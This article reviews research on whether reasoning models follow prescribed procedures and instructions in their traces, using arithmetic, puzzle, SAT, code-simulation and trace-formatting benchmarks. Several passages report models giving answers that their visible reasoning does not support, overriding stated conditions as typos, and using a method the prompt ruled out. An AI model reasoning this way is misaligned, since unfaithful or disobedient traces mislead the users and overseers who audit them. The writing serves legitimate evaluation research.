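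Panda and colleagues tested no commercial frontier models, and other studies suggest that these can handle many more steps. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single response while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Their task is easier in one respect, because a model can add numbers in any order, whereas most steps in Panda's procedures need an earlier result. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave newer models a starting value and a list of changes to apply in order. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra were still reliable at 320 changes, the most tested, while Gemini 3.7 Flash began to fail at about 276. Both studies graded only the final result, so they don't show whether the intermediate steps were correct.

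### ProcBench and simulated code

*ProcBench* (Fujisawa, Nobe and colleagues, 2024) had already combined full instructions with a check of every intermediate state. Its 5,520 examples cover 23 simple tasks, mostly on strings and lists, with 2 to 25 steps. In one task, the model must delete letters from a string in a given order and list every intermediate string. Starting from "hchouumkd", deleting c gives "hhouumkd", and deleting u then gives "hhoumkd".

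ProcBench compares these states with the reference and counts only exact matches. Its main score, prefix accuracy, is the number of matching states before the first mismatch divided by the length of the reference list or the model's list, whichever is longer. A model loses points for adding steps as well as for omitting them. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best of the seven models overall, scored 0.80 on procedures of 2 to 6 steps and 0.60 on those of 17 to 25. Those models are long out of date, and the scores depend partly on GPT-4o, which converted every response into a standard format before grading.

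In ProcBench, the share of correct final states followed almost the same curve as the share of completely correct sequences, so right answers after a wrong step were apparently much less common than in Panda's test. The type of task may explain the difference, since a wrong letter in a string usually stays there until the end, while an arithmetic procedure can drop a wrong value or round it away.

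Simulating a computer program is a similar test, because the code prescribes every step. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, asked four reasoning models to predict the output of 427 Python programs, with 12 inputs for each. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model and the type of input. (The paper calls the OpenAI model o4-mini in some places and GPT-4o in others.) Three of the six researchers labelled the traces that ended in a wrong output, recording the statement where each trace first departed from the real execution and the cause of the error. All six sorted the causes into nine categories.

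Nearly half of the failures on valid inputs were computation errors. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash evaluated 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9 instead of 8. Skipped statements and misreported results each accounted for about 8%. In one misreported result, Gemini reached the correct string, "aaayyyaba", but then output "aaayyyaab". As with Mistral's 12, grading only the answer would not show that the model had executed the procedure correctly.

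Abdollahi and colleagues also tested whether the models could recover from computation errors. They calculated the correct value with Python and gave it to the model along with the correct part of its trace. This fixed 58% of the errors, but a person first had to find the mistake and write the calculation. Because the researchers annotated only failures, their study can't show how often a model reached the right output despite a wrong step.

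### Traces that don't support the count

Dai and Fan's main test was simpler than any of these procedures. They gave 205 models a sequence of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated and separated by commas, and asked for only the number of items. Each model was usually exact up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627.

Dai and Fan examined the reasoning models' stored traces to find out why reasoning did not raise the median limit. A language model helped classify the traces under a fixed rubric. In 434 of the 697 traces with wrong answers, the visible reasoning did not lead to the number the model returned. Some traces described a counting method without doing any counting, some broke off early, and some contradicted the answer. Others started with a number and then gave checks that agreed with it.

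Correct answers could be just as poorly supported by the trace. Of 80 correct answers to sequences longer than the model's usual limit, 30 had no actual count in the trace. One model stopped counting at 93 and then gave the correct answer, writing "I'll settle on 198 as my count".

Counting identical items is unusually hard to do in writing. Every value in Panda's procedures has a name, such as S41, so a model can find it again and a program can check it. In a run of identical letters, nothing distinguishes the 41st "a" from the 42nd. Many of the models wrote out a numbered copy of the sequence and counted that, but the copy often ended in the wrong place. In one trace, the model counted to 1,000 before noting that it still had to count the actual string.

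The counting prompt didn't prescribe a method, so a trace without a count did not break an instruction about procedure. The traces are also less complete than Panda's outputs, because for some providers the stored text is a summary of a hidden trace. The model may have done some of the missing counting in text that Dai and Fan could not see.

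## Logic puzzles: turning free text into claims that can be checked

Most traces are ordinary prose, without named values that a program can look up. A model working on a logic puzzle may write that a square has to be empty, give only part of the reason, then doubt the claim two paragraphs later without resolving it. A program that has the solution can check whether the square is empty, but only after the claim and the reasons for it have been identified in the text.

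*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) presents a system that extracts checkable claims from a model's free-text reasoning about grid puzzles from Simon Tatham's online collection. Apple's pipeline used text-matching rules to find complete lists of moves, but this system looks for individual claims, so it can also use the parts of a trace where the model never writes out a full solution.

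### From sentences to claims

One of the puzzles is Tents, in which a player places tents on a grid that already contains trees. There are as many tents as trees, and each tent stands directly above, below or beside its own tree. No two tents may touch, even diagonally. Numbers at the edge show how many tents belong in each row and column. Here is a small invented example.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Tents in row |
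|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | tree | | | | 1 |
| Row 2 | tree | | | | 0 |
| Row 3 | | | | | 1 |
| Row 4 | | | | tree | 1 |
| Tents in column | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |

The only solution has tents at row 1, column 2; row 3, column 1; and row 4, column 3. Now suppose a model's trace contains this passage:

> Column 4 has no tents, so the tree at row 4, column 4 must have its tent at row 4, column 3. Tents can't touch, so row 3, column 2 is empty. Row 3 still needs one tent. The tree at row 2, column 1 gets its tent at row 2, column 2.

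These four sentences contain seven claims.

| Claim | Rests on | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| A. Column 4 has no tents | the puzzle's numbers | correct |
| B. There is a tree at row 4, column 4 | the grid | correct |
| C. There is a tent at row 4, column 3 | A and B | correct |
| D. There is no tent at row 3, column 2 | C | correct |
| E. Row 3 still needs one tent | row 3's number, which the trace doesn't mention | not checked |
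| F. There is a tree at row 2, column 1 | the grid | correct |
| G. There is a tent at row 2, column 2 | F | wrong |

To get such a list, Berdoz and colleagues split the trace into sentences and run two extractors. The first applies text-matching rules, then uses a language model to fill in what the rules missed. The second uses a language model that works from the text alone. The model, GPT-5.2, also discards claims in the combined list that the text doesn't support. A language model also decides whether the trace counts the grid's rows from 0 or from 1.

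A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then links the claims. For each one, it receives the trace up to that point and all the earlier claims, and it may choose one rule from a fixed list to explain how the claim came about. The list for Tents has eight rules. The step from C to D, for instance, uses the rule that tents can't touch. When an argument relies on a premise that isn't in the trace, as in claim E, the model inserts a placeholder for it.

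Finally, the puzzle program checks placements such as C and G against the solution, and statements about trees and numbers against the puzzle itself. It skips claims like E, whose truth depends on which tents the model has already placed, because tracking half-finished boards through prose proved too unreliable. The skipped claims averaged less than 15% of the total for every model and grid size. If the model assumes a tent only to show that it leads to a contradiction, the program doesn't count the assumption as an error.

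### Depth and efficiency

The claims and links form a claim graph, with an arrow from each premise to each claim that follows from it. A claim's depth is the number of arrows on the longest path to it from a claim with no premises. In the example, A, B and F have depth 0, C and G have depth 1, and D has depth 2. The first-error depth is the depth of the earliest wrong claim, which here is 1.

An error's depth differs from its position in the text. Claim G comes at the end of the passage, but its depth is only 1 because it rests directly on a tree in the grid. A low first-error depth shows that the argument behind the error was short, although Berdoz and colleagues describe it as an early error.

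They also define an efficiency score for puzzles that the model solved:

η = (log|V| − H) / (log|V| − log|C*|)

|V| is the number of claims in the graph. C* is the smallest set of claims that gives the whole solution, such as the three tent positions above, and |C*| is the size of that set. H is the entropy of the reasoning, a measure of how widely it spreads across the claims.

The calculation of H starts with one unit of flow, divided equally among the claims that have no incoming arrows. Each claim splits what it receives equally among its outgoing arrows. If p(v) is claim v's share of the total flow through all the claims, then H = −Σ p(v) log p(v). When k claims receive equal flow and the rest receive none, H is log k.

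Take 8 claims, 2 of which are enough to state the solution, and suppose the reasoning is as concentrated as if it ran evenly through 4. With logarithms to base 2, log 8 is 3, H is log 4 = 2, and log 2 is 1:

η = (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 0.5

The score would be 0 if the reasoning ran evenly through all 8 claims and 1 if it ran through only 2.

The name "efficiency" is misleading, though. Berdoz and colleagues describe low entropy as reasoning that follows a single path, but their formula gives a single path high entropy. If each of the 8 claims leads only to the next, the whole unit of flow passes through every claim, so H is log 8 and the score is 0, even though the argument is direct and has no wasted steps. If 7 separate claims all support the eighth, H is about 2.4 and the score rises to 0.3. Scores are higher for graphs in which many claims converge on a few. This suits puzzles where a player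 combines clues, but a low score doesn't prove that a trace rambles.

### What the puzzle results showed

The benchmark has 21 kinds of puzzle at four difficulty levels, with five puzzles of each kind per level. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each model solved.

| Model | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8 | 69.5 | 58.1 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1 | 53.3 | 44.8 | 0.0 |
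| Kimi K2 | 77.1 | 56.2 | 41.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.5 | 44.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 |

The tested models, which date from 2025, wrote more on hard puzzles. Kimi K2's average output grew from about 10,600 tokens to 61,300, while its accuracy fell almost to zero.

Some of the failures probably have little to do with logic. All four models scored zero at every level of Unruly, including the trivial one. The task is to colour squares black or white, but the puzzle's description doesn't specify which symbols to use for the two colours. All four models also failed every trivial Rectangles puzzle, which has only two cells, although GPT-5 solved all five at the next level. Berdoz and colleagues count badly formatted answers as wrong, so the accuracy figures mix reasoning errors with formatting errors.

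The graph results come from 85 correct solutions to Tents puzzles, on grids from 4×4 to 7×7. Efficiency had a correlation of 0.33 with claim accuracy (the share of checked claims that were correct) and −0.05 with the number of tokens. The 0.33 correlation is modest, accounting for only about 11% of the variation. Within individual models, the correlation with claim accuracy was statistically significant only for Qwen3.

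The near-zero correlation with length means that a long trace isn't necessarily diffuse. But length was a better guide to errors than efficiency was. Claim accuracy had a correlation of −0.58 with token count and −0.67 with the number of claims. Berdoz and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, because harder puzzles produce both longer traces and more mistakes. Grid size can't be the only explanation, since the correlation between tokens and claim accuracy was −0.77 among the 7×7 puzzles alone. Someone looking for traces with false statements would do better to start with the longest.

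In 35 traces that solved their puzzles, 90% of the checked claims were correct on average, compared with 78% in 10 traces that failed. So even the successful traces typically contained false claims, which is consistent with Panda's arithmetic, where right answers also followed wrong steps. Ten failed traces are too few for precise figures, and the extractor may have introduced some of the false claims.

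### When the extractor makes the mistake

Here, language models identify the claims in the trace and how they connect, so an error in the graph can come from the model under test or from the models reading its trace. A simulator that executes a list of moves doesn't add this second source of error, because it doesn't interpret the list.

The claims are fairly stable. When Berdoz and colleagues processed the same trace three times, any two runs agreed on 79% to 98% of the claims that either had found, depending on which model wrote the trace. The links between claims are less reliable. Of 200 inferences the researchers checked by hand, 151 (75.5%) were fully correct. Most of the others lacked a premise, and few had an invented connection. If such errors are independent, there is about a 25% chance that all five inferences in a five-step argument are extracted correctly.

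The instructions to GPT-5 mini also push it towards finding links, because they tell it to treat a claim as derived if any rule can reasonably explain it and encourage placeholders for missing premises. A bare guess can therefore enter the graph as a deduction. In the example, no real argument supports claim G, but the pipeline could still record it as following from the tree next to it.

It is hard to tell how much this affects the efficiency score. On 7×7 grids, removing or adding a single link changed the score by only about 4%. But the average successful trace in the comparison above had 168 claims, and if a quarter of its inferences contain an error, the graph has many errors at once. Berdoz and colleagues also tried six extractors and report that efficiency varied by only 1.9%. The averages they print seem to vary more. For Qwen3's traces, they range from 0.15 to 0.29, and the highest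 comes from using Qwen3 as the extractor.

The score also depends heavily on whether the pipeline includes the solution claims that the text-matching rules extract. In the stability test, the three models scored between 0.82 and 0.95 with those claims, and all scored about 0.15 without them. Efficiency figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version of the pipeline.

An extractor can also make an invalid trace look valid. In *VeryTrace*, Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026) describe how a language model that translates a trace into formal steps might leave out a condition that the trace violates. To prevent this, they have one model formalise the problem from the prompt alone before another translates the trace. A program then runs the calculations and tests whatever conditions it can, and a language model judges the remaining steps. Grid puzzles avoid part of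 this problem because the rules and the solution are already in the program, where the extractor can't change them.

GPT-5 was the most accurate of the four models, but all the graphs come from the other three, because OpenAI withholds its raw traces.

### Obeying the puzzle and obeying the prompt

A wrong claim in the graph often means that the model broke a rule of the puzzle. For example, claim G puts a tent in row 2, where no tents are allowed. The graph shows that the placement is wrong and that the trace never used the number for row 2, which is a good clue to why the model made the mistake. But the program compares placements with the solution, so it would also reject a misplaced tent that had not yet broken a rule.

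The program tests only whether each claim is true, so it would also accept a lucky guess. If the passage had ended by placing a tent at row 3, column 1, without giving a reason, that claim would have passed. GPT-5 mini's unchecked links are the only record of whether each claim follows from those before it.

The graph contains even less about instructions on method. Berdoz and colleagues told the models to solve the puzzle without running code and to give the final answer without an explanation, but let them choose their strategy. They didn't try prescribing one, such as starting with the rows and columns that have no tents. If they had, the order of the claims and the rule attached to each could show whether the model complied.

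Such a test would benefit from the distinction Zhong and colleagues draw between conditions that apply only at the end, such as a robot reaching its target, and conditions that apply at every step, such as a robot never entering a forbidden cell. Checking only the robot's final position would miss an earlier trip through the forbidden cell.

A checker can also compare claims with each other instead of with a solution. *SymStep* (2026) describes a puzzle about three people's drinks and jobs. The trace correctly deduces that Adam is the engineer and Chris is the teacher, but the final answer swaps their jobs. Comparing each new deduction with those already accepted exposes the contradiction without needing the right answer. However, a set of claims can be consistent and still wrong, and if the checker accepts a false claim early on, a later true claim that contradicts it will look like the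 mistake.

Chen and colleagues avoid extraction by asking a model questions whose answers are short enough for a program to grade. Their program explores the possible positions of a puzzle and records which ones can still lead to a solution. The researchers then give the model one position at a time and ask either whether the puzzle is still solvable from there or what the next move should be.

This gives useful scores even when a model cannot solve complete puzzles. OpenAI's o1 solved none of the full Sudoku puzzles in a preliminary test, but it judged 81.0% of Sudoku positions correctly and chose a correct next move in 70.2%. GPT-4o, a model without reasoning training, judged 52.4% of positions correctly, barely better than chance. It recognised only 6.4% of the unsolvable positions because it called nearly everything solvable.

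The questions about the next move also show a clear failure to follow instructions. A move means adding or removing a single digit, and the prompt includes whether the position is solvable. If it isn't, the model should return to the previous position. The most common error was failing to do this, sometimes by going back too far. The next most common error for the two reasoning models was to remove the last digit and immediately try another, which might be a sensible way to solve a Sudoku but uses two moves when the task allows only one.

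Chen and colleagues read o1's mistakes about solvability and attributed 39.2% of them to misinterpreting the information in the puzzle. For example, one clue made clear that Joey's cake and the $125 cake were different, but o1 still gave Joey the $125 cake. These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025. Researchers picked the positions the models had to handle, so the results don't show whether a model would have reached those positions, or made the same mistakes, in its own trace.

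### Solving the familiar puzzle instead

A trace can be almost flawless and still answer the wrong question. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) studied this in *PHANTOM RECALL* by turning 25 well-known puzzles into 149 variants with different answers.

In a classic puzzle, an ant on each corner of a triangle picks a direction at random, and the task is to find the probability that two of them collide. The ants avoid each other in two of the eight combinations of directions, so the answer is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants pick the clockwise direction, so the answer is 0. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4 to the altered version, but their calculation was correct for the classic puzzle, so a program that checked only their arithmetic would find no error.

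The error is in how the traces restate the problem. One trace explicitly reinterprets "randomly pick the clockwise direction" as "randomly pick a direction". The original wording is odd enough that a person might also suspect a mistake, so this may be a misguided correction rather than a failure to read. That explanation is less likely for another variant, in which a man has to measure out four litres with some jugs, but one of the jugs already holds exactly four litres. He doesn't need to pour anything, yet the printed model answer is one pour.

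The models were almost perfect on the original puzzles. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 got 59.7% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also had people annotate 50 traces from five open-weight models. The annotators treated each sentence as a step, divided it into a premise and a conclusion, and judged the two parts separately.

| Premise | Conclusion | Label |
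|---|---|---|
| right | right | logically sound |
| right | wrong | deductive failure |
| wrong | wrong | compounded failure |
| wrong | right | fortuitous correctness |

A fifth label covers sentences that only restate something. About half of all steps were logically sound, and between 25% and 35% were deductive or compounded failures. Fortuitous correctness accounted for less than 6%, but the category is still useful because checking claims against the solution would count those steps as correct.

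Pairs of annotators agreed on 89% to 93% of their labels. GPT-4o's labels, produced with a detailed version of the same guidelines, matched the humans' labels 71% of the time. Human labels are therefore more reliable here, but 50 traces are a small sample, and the models that produced them were much weaker than o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A stricter prompt raised the open-weight models' accuracy by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points, but four of the five still scored below 40%. The prompt included instructions to read the problem twice and not to use memorised solutions or assume "standard" interpretations.

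Models that make these errors may overlook the altered condition, or they may notice it and carry on regardless. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tried to separate the two. In one of their puzzles, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model interpreted this as temporarily infertile and produced the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the classic rabbit puzzle. In another puzzle, the prompt states that the problem is not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and the model dismissed the statement as a typo. Both traces show that the model read the condition before overriding it.

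To measure this on a larger scale, Jang and colleagues had a language model judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each trace reflected the altered conditions. On altered competition mathematics problems, 82% of traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B did, compared with 76% from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model without reasoning training. But among the traces that reflected the conditions, QwQ-32B's reached the right answer less often (49% compared with 59%). The margins of error are about seven points either way. A second set of problems gave a similar gap in accuracy (48% compared with 56%), so the reasoning model may well have been worse at sticking to conditions it had understood.

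They also estimated how much of each trace follows the solution to the original problem rather than the altered one. A program converts each paragraph into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then tests which solution the paragraph is closer to. Accuracy held up until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then dropped sharply. The measure is crude because it could count a paragraph that mentions the original solution to reject it. But it can detect a drift towards the wrong problem that a check of individual calculations would miss.

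### Looking for failure in the pattern of sentences

Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, asked whether a program can detect failing reasoning without understanding any of the claims. They used Boolean satisfiability problems, in which a model must decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true. For example, "(A or B) and (not A or B)" is satisfiable because it is true whenever B is true, while "A and not A" is unsatisfiable. A solver program supplies the correct answers.

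Text-matching rules label each sentence by its apparent function, such as planning, assigning a value, checking part of the formula, backtracking or announcing the answer. Another program then measures patterns in the labels, including how often the trace returns to a recent sequence and how much the transitions between labels vary.

In 105 cases where Llama3-8B failed on a satisfiable formula that Qwen3-14B solved, Llama's traces were more repetitive and less varied than Qwen's. They also began stating the answer earlier, 77% of the way through instead of 90%. They mentioned about as much of the formula as Qwen's traces did, so neglecting parts of it doesn't explain the failures.

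However, Llama and Qwen models write differently even when both are right. When Sourav and Balwani compared right and wrong traces from the same model, most of the pattern disappeared or reversed. OLMo2-13B's wrong traces were less repetitive than its right ones. More frequent backtracking was the only clear sign of wrong traces for all three models in that comparison.

The early-warning results have a similar weakness. A detector based on these patterns flagged 80.2% of Llama3-8B's wrong traces before the final answer, typically 23 sentences in advance. The figure was 78.2% for OLMo2-13B but only 35.7% for Llama3-70B. Sourav and Balwani don't report how many correct traces the detector flagged by mistake, and they acknowledge that practical use would require that number. Without it, the percentages can't show whether the detector is useful, because one that flagged every trace would score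 100%.

The patterns were more revealing on unsatisfiable formulas, where the model has to show that no assignment works. Llama3-70B usually declared these formulas satisfiable. In its wrong traces, it checked candidate assignments more and searched for contradictions less, so it seemed to be using a method that suits satisfiable formulas. A prompt that told it to split the problem into cases and look for a contradiction in each raised its accuracy from 13.3% to 85.0%, while asking it to try again gave 10.0%.

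That is a large improvement, but besides suggesting a method, the prompt pointed out that the previous answer had been "satisfiable", warned that the formula might be unsatisfiable, and told the model to try to prove that it was. Every formula in the test was unsatisfiable, and the grading required only the right label, not a valid proof, so a model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would have scored 100%. The traces contained more searching for contradictions after the new prompt, so the model apparently followed the instruction at least in part. To find out how much the method itself helped, the researchers would have to give the same prompt with satisfiable formulas and check the proofs.

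## Instructions about how the model should reason

A prompt can also include instructions about the trace, such as which language to think in or how many words to use. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which DeepSeek-R1 had to add 10 and 5 while reasoning in fewer than five words. Its trace began "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words", which was already over the limit. The answer, 15, was correct and would itself have met the limit.

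### One rule for the trace or the answer

ReasonIF, which Kwon and colleagues published at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, consists of 300 questions, each with one of six kinds of instruction. The questions range from school word problems to competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Depending on the instruction, the model must think in a particular language, stay under a word limit, end with an exact disclaimer, put its reasoning in JSON (a structured data format), write in capitals, or avoid commas. A language-identification program checks the language, and text-matching rules check the rest.

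Kwon and colleagues gave six open-weight models each question twice, changing only where the instruction applied. In one version the models had to follow it in the reasoning trace, and in the other they had to write out their reasoning between tags in the answer and follow it there. On average, the models complied in 15.6% of traces and 57.3% of answers. Qwen3-235B-Thinking complied most often in both, at 25.0% and 78.7%.

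Compliance varied widely between instructions. No model ever followed an instruction to write its trace in JSON or in capitals, although gpt-oss-120b followed the JSON instruction 75% of the time when it applied to the answer. But DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the right language, perhaps because DeepSeek had rewarded it during training for keeping the trace in the target language. Kwon and colleagues suspect that models often don't follow instructions about their traces because training mostly rewards the result.

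In this comparison, instructions are somewhat easier to follow in the answer than in the trace. A model that writes its reasoning in the answer has already worked through the problem in its trace, where no rule applied. The reasoning in the answer is therefore probably shorter and tidier, which makes it easier to avoid commas or stay under a word limit. But length can hardly explain why no model managed to write its trace in JSON, even on school word problems.

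Another possibility is that the models don't know which part of their output counts as reasoning. Kwon and colleagues tried a prompt that named the tags around the trace, and the scores of the three models they tested hardly changed.

### What a model scores by ignoring the instruction

Some traces satisfy an instruction by accident, so even a low score can overstate compliance. This is why Kwon and colleagues didn't use one word limit for every question. A limit of 80 words might be easy to meet on a school problem and nearly impossible on a competition problem, so the score would mostly reflect how much the model usually writes.

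The word limit comes from traces that a model wrote without any formatting instruction. It is the 20th percentile of their word counts, calculated separately for each source of questions. About one trace in five is therefore shorter than the limit even without the instruction, so a model that ignores the limit should score about 20%. Only a higher score suggests that the instruction made its traces shorter.

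However, this holds for only one of the six models. The paper's main text describes a separate limit for each model, but an appendix explains that the benchmark uses limits from gpt-oss-120b, which typically writes the shortest traces. A model that usually writes more would score below 20% if it ignored the instruction. If only 2% of its ordinary traces were short enough, a score of 15% would be evidence that the instruction shortened its traces, even though 15% is below the 20% supposedly expected from a model that ignores the limit.

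The language instruction has a similar problem, because 14 of its 52 prompts ask for English. The table gives approximate scores for a model that ignores every instruction and always thinks in English.

| Instruction | Prompts | Score if ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Think in a given language | 52 | 27% |
| Stay under a word limit | 53 | 20% for gpt-oss-120b, probably less for the others |
| End with an exact disclaimer | 49 | 0% |
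| Use JSON | 47 | 0% |
| Write in capitals | 43 | 0% |
| Avoid commas | 56 | close to 0% |

Such a model would pass up to about 25 of the 300 prompts, or 8%. The average score was 15.6%, so as much as half of the measured compliance might have occurred without any instructions. Kwon and colleagues also report that every model scored above 27% on language, but scores near 27% are very weak evidence of compliance.

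### Harder problems, second attempts and extra training

The models complied less on harder problems. Kwon and colleagues correlated each model's accuracy with its compliance in the trace across the five sources of questions, and the correlations averaged 0.78. But each correlation is based on only five points. Harder problems also lead to longer traces, which give a model more chances to break a rule. After the researchers adjusted for trace length, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.34 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking and from 0.39 to 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1. It hardly changed for three of the other four models.

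Difficulty seems to affect answers as well. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's answers followed instructions more often than its traces did, by 70 percentage points on school word problems but only 26 points on competition problems. Its answers must therefore have complied much less often on the harder problems, unless its traces complied more often.

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern on MathIF, a benchmark of 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three instructions that apply to the answer. The best of 23 models, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions on 50.7% of the problems. Compliance was highest on school problems and declined as traces grew longer, perhaps because more text separates the instruction from the answer. The instructions also made most models worse at mathematics. Qwen3-14B solved 71.4% of the problems without them and 64.3%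 with them.

Kwon and colleagues tried two ways of improving compliance in the trace. The first was to tell models that their trace had broken the instruction and let them try again. This raised average compliance by 16.6 percentage points, though every model stayed below 45%. The gains were largest for word limits, but those gains may be weak evidence of better compliance. The retry prompt contained the first trace, so the model often had less left to work out and wrote less.

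The other approach was to train the model further. The researchers collected traces from gpt-oss-20b, rewrote them to comply with various instructions, and trained the same model on 238 of the rewritten traces. Its compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. It wrote its traces in capitals 35% of the time when told to, up from 0%, but in JSON only 9% of the time. After training on another 715 examples, it complied 44% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 68%. Kwon and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to differences between the training examples and the test questions.

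A model that learns to write its reasoning in capitals from so few examples probably already had the ability, so its earlier score of zero more likely reflects a strong habit than a lack of skill.

### Opening with a fixed sentence

An even simpler test is to ask for one particular sentence. In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) told open-weight reasoning models to begin their thinking with "I am a large language model." while answering 198 graduate-level science questions. They counted the sentence as at the beginning if it appeared within the first 100 words of the trace.

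Only Qwen3-8B and Magistral Small did this more than half the time, and only slightly more. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote the sentence in about 90% of its outputs, but usually at the end of its reasoning. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B tended to put it at the start of the answer instead. The instruction evidently affected what these three models wrote, but they put the sentence in the wrong place. Qwen3-1.7B almost never wrote it.

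The failures persisted when the models were told to open with a more useful sentence, saying they would verify that they understood the question before solving it. The first sentence's irrelevance to solving a science question is therefore unlikely to be the only cause. Compliance also depended on the subject. Magistral Small followed the instruction better on coding questions and worse on mathematics, while Qwen3-8B followed it better on mathematics.

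Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, offer a partial explanation for why traces break such instructions. They tested eight instructions about the trace, including writing in Spanish, numbering every sentence and avoiding a given word. For four of the eight, including writing in capitals and numbering sentences, about 98% of the failed traces broke the rule with their first word. Qwen3-32B starts its thinking with "Okay" more than 99% of the time, whatever the instruction, so it breaks the capitals rule immediately in those traces.

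The instructions made permitted openings more likely, but the combined probability of these openings stayed below 0.25%. A checker that looks only at the finished text would record the same failure for a model that had not processed the instructions.

This habit doesn't fully explain the results of the fixed-sentence test, because a trace could begin with "Okay" and still include the required sentence within 100 words. The habit is weaker in some newer models. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from 2026, complied about half the time across the eight instructions, while Qwen3-32B complied less than a tenth of the time.

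### Form and method

All of these instructions concern form, meaning features of the text that a program can check without being able to solve the problem. An instruction about method specifies which operations the model should carry out and in what order. A trace can follow either kind of instruction without following the other. For example, it can be written entirely in capitals, as instructed, but use a different method from the one prescribed.

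Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, tested an instruction about method on six models that accept images. Each image showed a single line spiralling out from a point marked S to one marked E, with eight dots of different colours along it. The model had to list the colours in order. More turns in the spiral brought neighbouring stretches of the line closer together. As the turns increased, the models became much less accurate, while people still got at least 98.6% of the images right.

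The researchers then added a procedure to the prompt. They told the model to start at S, move to the dot that a continuous line connects to its current position, and repeat until the line ended. They made this connection the "sole criterion" for choosing a dot and explicitly ruled out choosing one because it was nearby. The table shows accuracy in percent, with thinking switched on and 200 images per condition.

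| Model | Loose spiral, no procedure | Loose spiral, procedure | Dense spiral, no procedure | Dense spiral, procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 91.0 | 68.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5 | 94.0 | 72.5 | 71.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5 | 96.5 | 19.5 | 29.0 |
| GLM-4.6V | 84.0 | 77.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.5 | 75.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.5 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

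Kimi K3 improved, but none of the other five models did. On loose spirals, all five became less accurate.

On loose spirals, the traces mostly move from one dot to the next, as the procedure requires. On dense ones, the models increasingly switch to other methods, such as dividing the spiral into rings, estimating coordinates, or sorting the dots by their angle around the centre. They do this even when the prompt contains a procedure they wrote themselves. GPT-5.4's own procedures all involve following the line from dot to dot, yet its reasoning on a dense spiral included "I need to assign each dot an angle along the spiral".

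Hong and colleagues measured the switch by counting keywords, which they consider only an indirect indicator, and some of GPT-5.4's published reasoning is summarized. Even so, the excerpts clearly show methods that the prompt had ruled out. GPT-5.4 still listed the dots correctly on 71% of the dense spirals, so some of those right answers probably came from a forbidden method.

It is less clear whether this is disobedience. In two smaller models that the researchers could examine internally, neighbouring lines weakened the signals that indicate where the line goes next. A model that can't detect the next dot can't follow the procedure, and working out the geometry may be its best chance of a right answer. To comply, it would have to guess the next dot or report that it had lost the line.

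Chen, Mao and colleagues wanted to instruct models to use certain kinds of reasoning more or less often, such as checking whether a method applies to the problem. They used the fixed sentence as a minimum check of whether this could work. When the models failed it, the researchers dropped the idea and had the models edit summaries of their traces instead. The decision was sensible, but it treated failure on form as a sign of failure on method and left the instructions about method untested.

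Other results give little reason to expect a close connection. In Panda and colleagues' arithmetic test, even small and medium-sized models completed most of a five-step procedure on average, although the study didn't require the steps to appear in the trace. Sourav and Balwani's prompt to split a problem into cases also changed how Llama3-70B reasoned.

A model that follows one instruction about form won't necessarily follow another. When Van Deventer and colleagues compared 12 models, those that were good at following one instruction to add or transform text tended to be good at following the others. The same was true of the two instructions to leave something out. But models that did well on one group tended to do slightly worse on the other, with an average correlation of −0.29. Since compliance with one instruction about form doesn't reliably predict compliance with another, it is unlikely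 to predict compliance with instructions about method.

The causes seem to differ too. Many failures to follow instructions about form happen at the first word, before the model starts on the problem. On the spirals, the models followed the method until it became hard. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same models both kinds of instruction on the same problems, for example by having them carry out one of Panda's procedures in capitals. A program could then check the capitalization and the values separately.

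### Whether traces should be controllable

Kwon and colleagues consider low compliance a defect. They argue that a user who can control the trace can audit it more easily, because a program can check reasoning written in structured steps or with explicit citations. They also expect compliant traces to make undesirable shortcuts less likely and to make it harder for malicious prompts to derail the model's reasoning.

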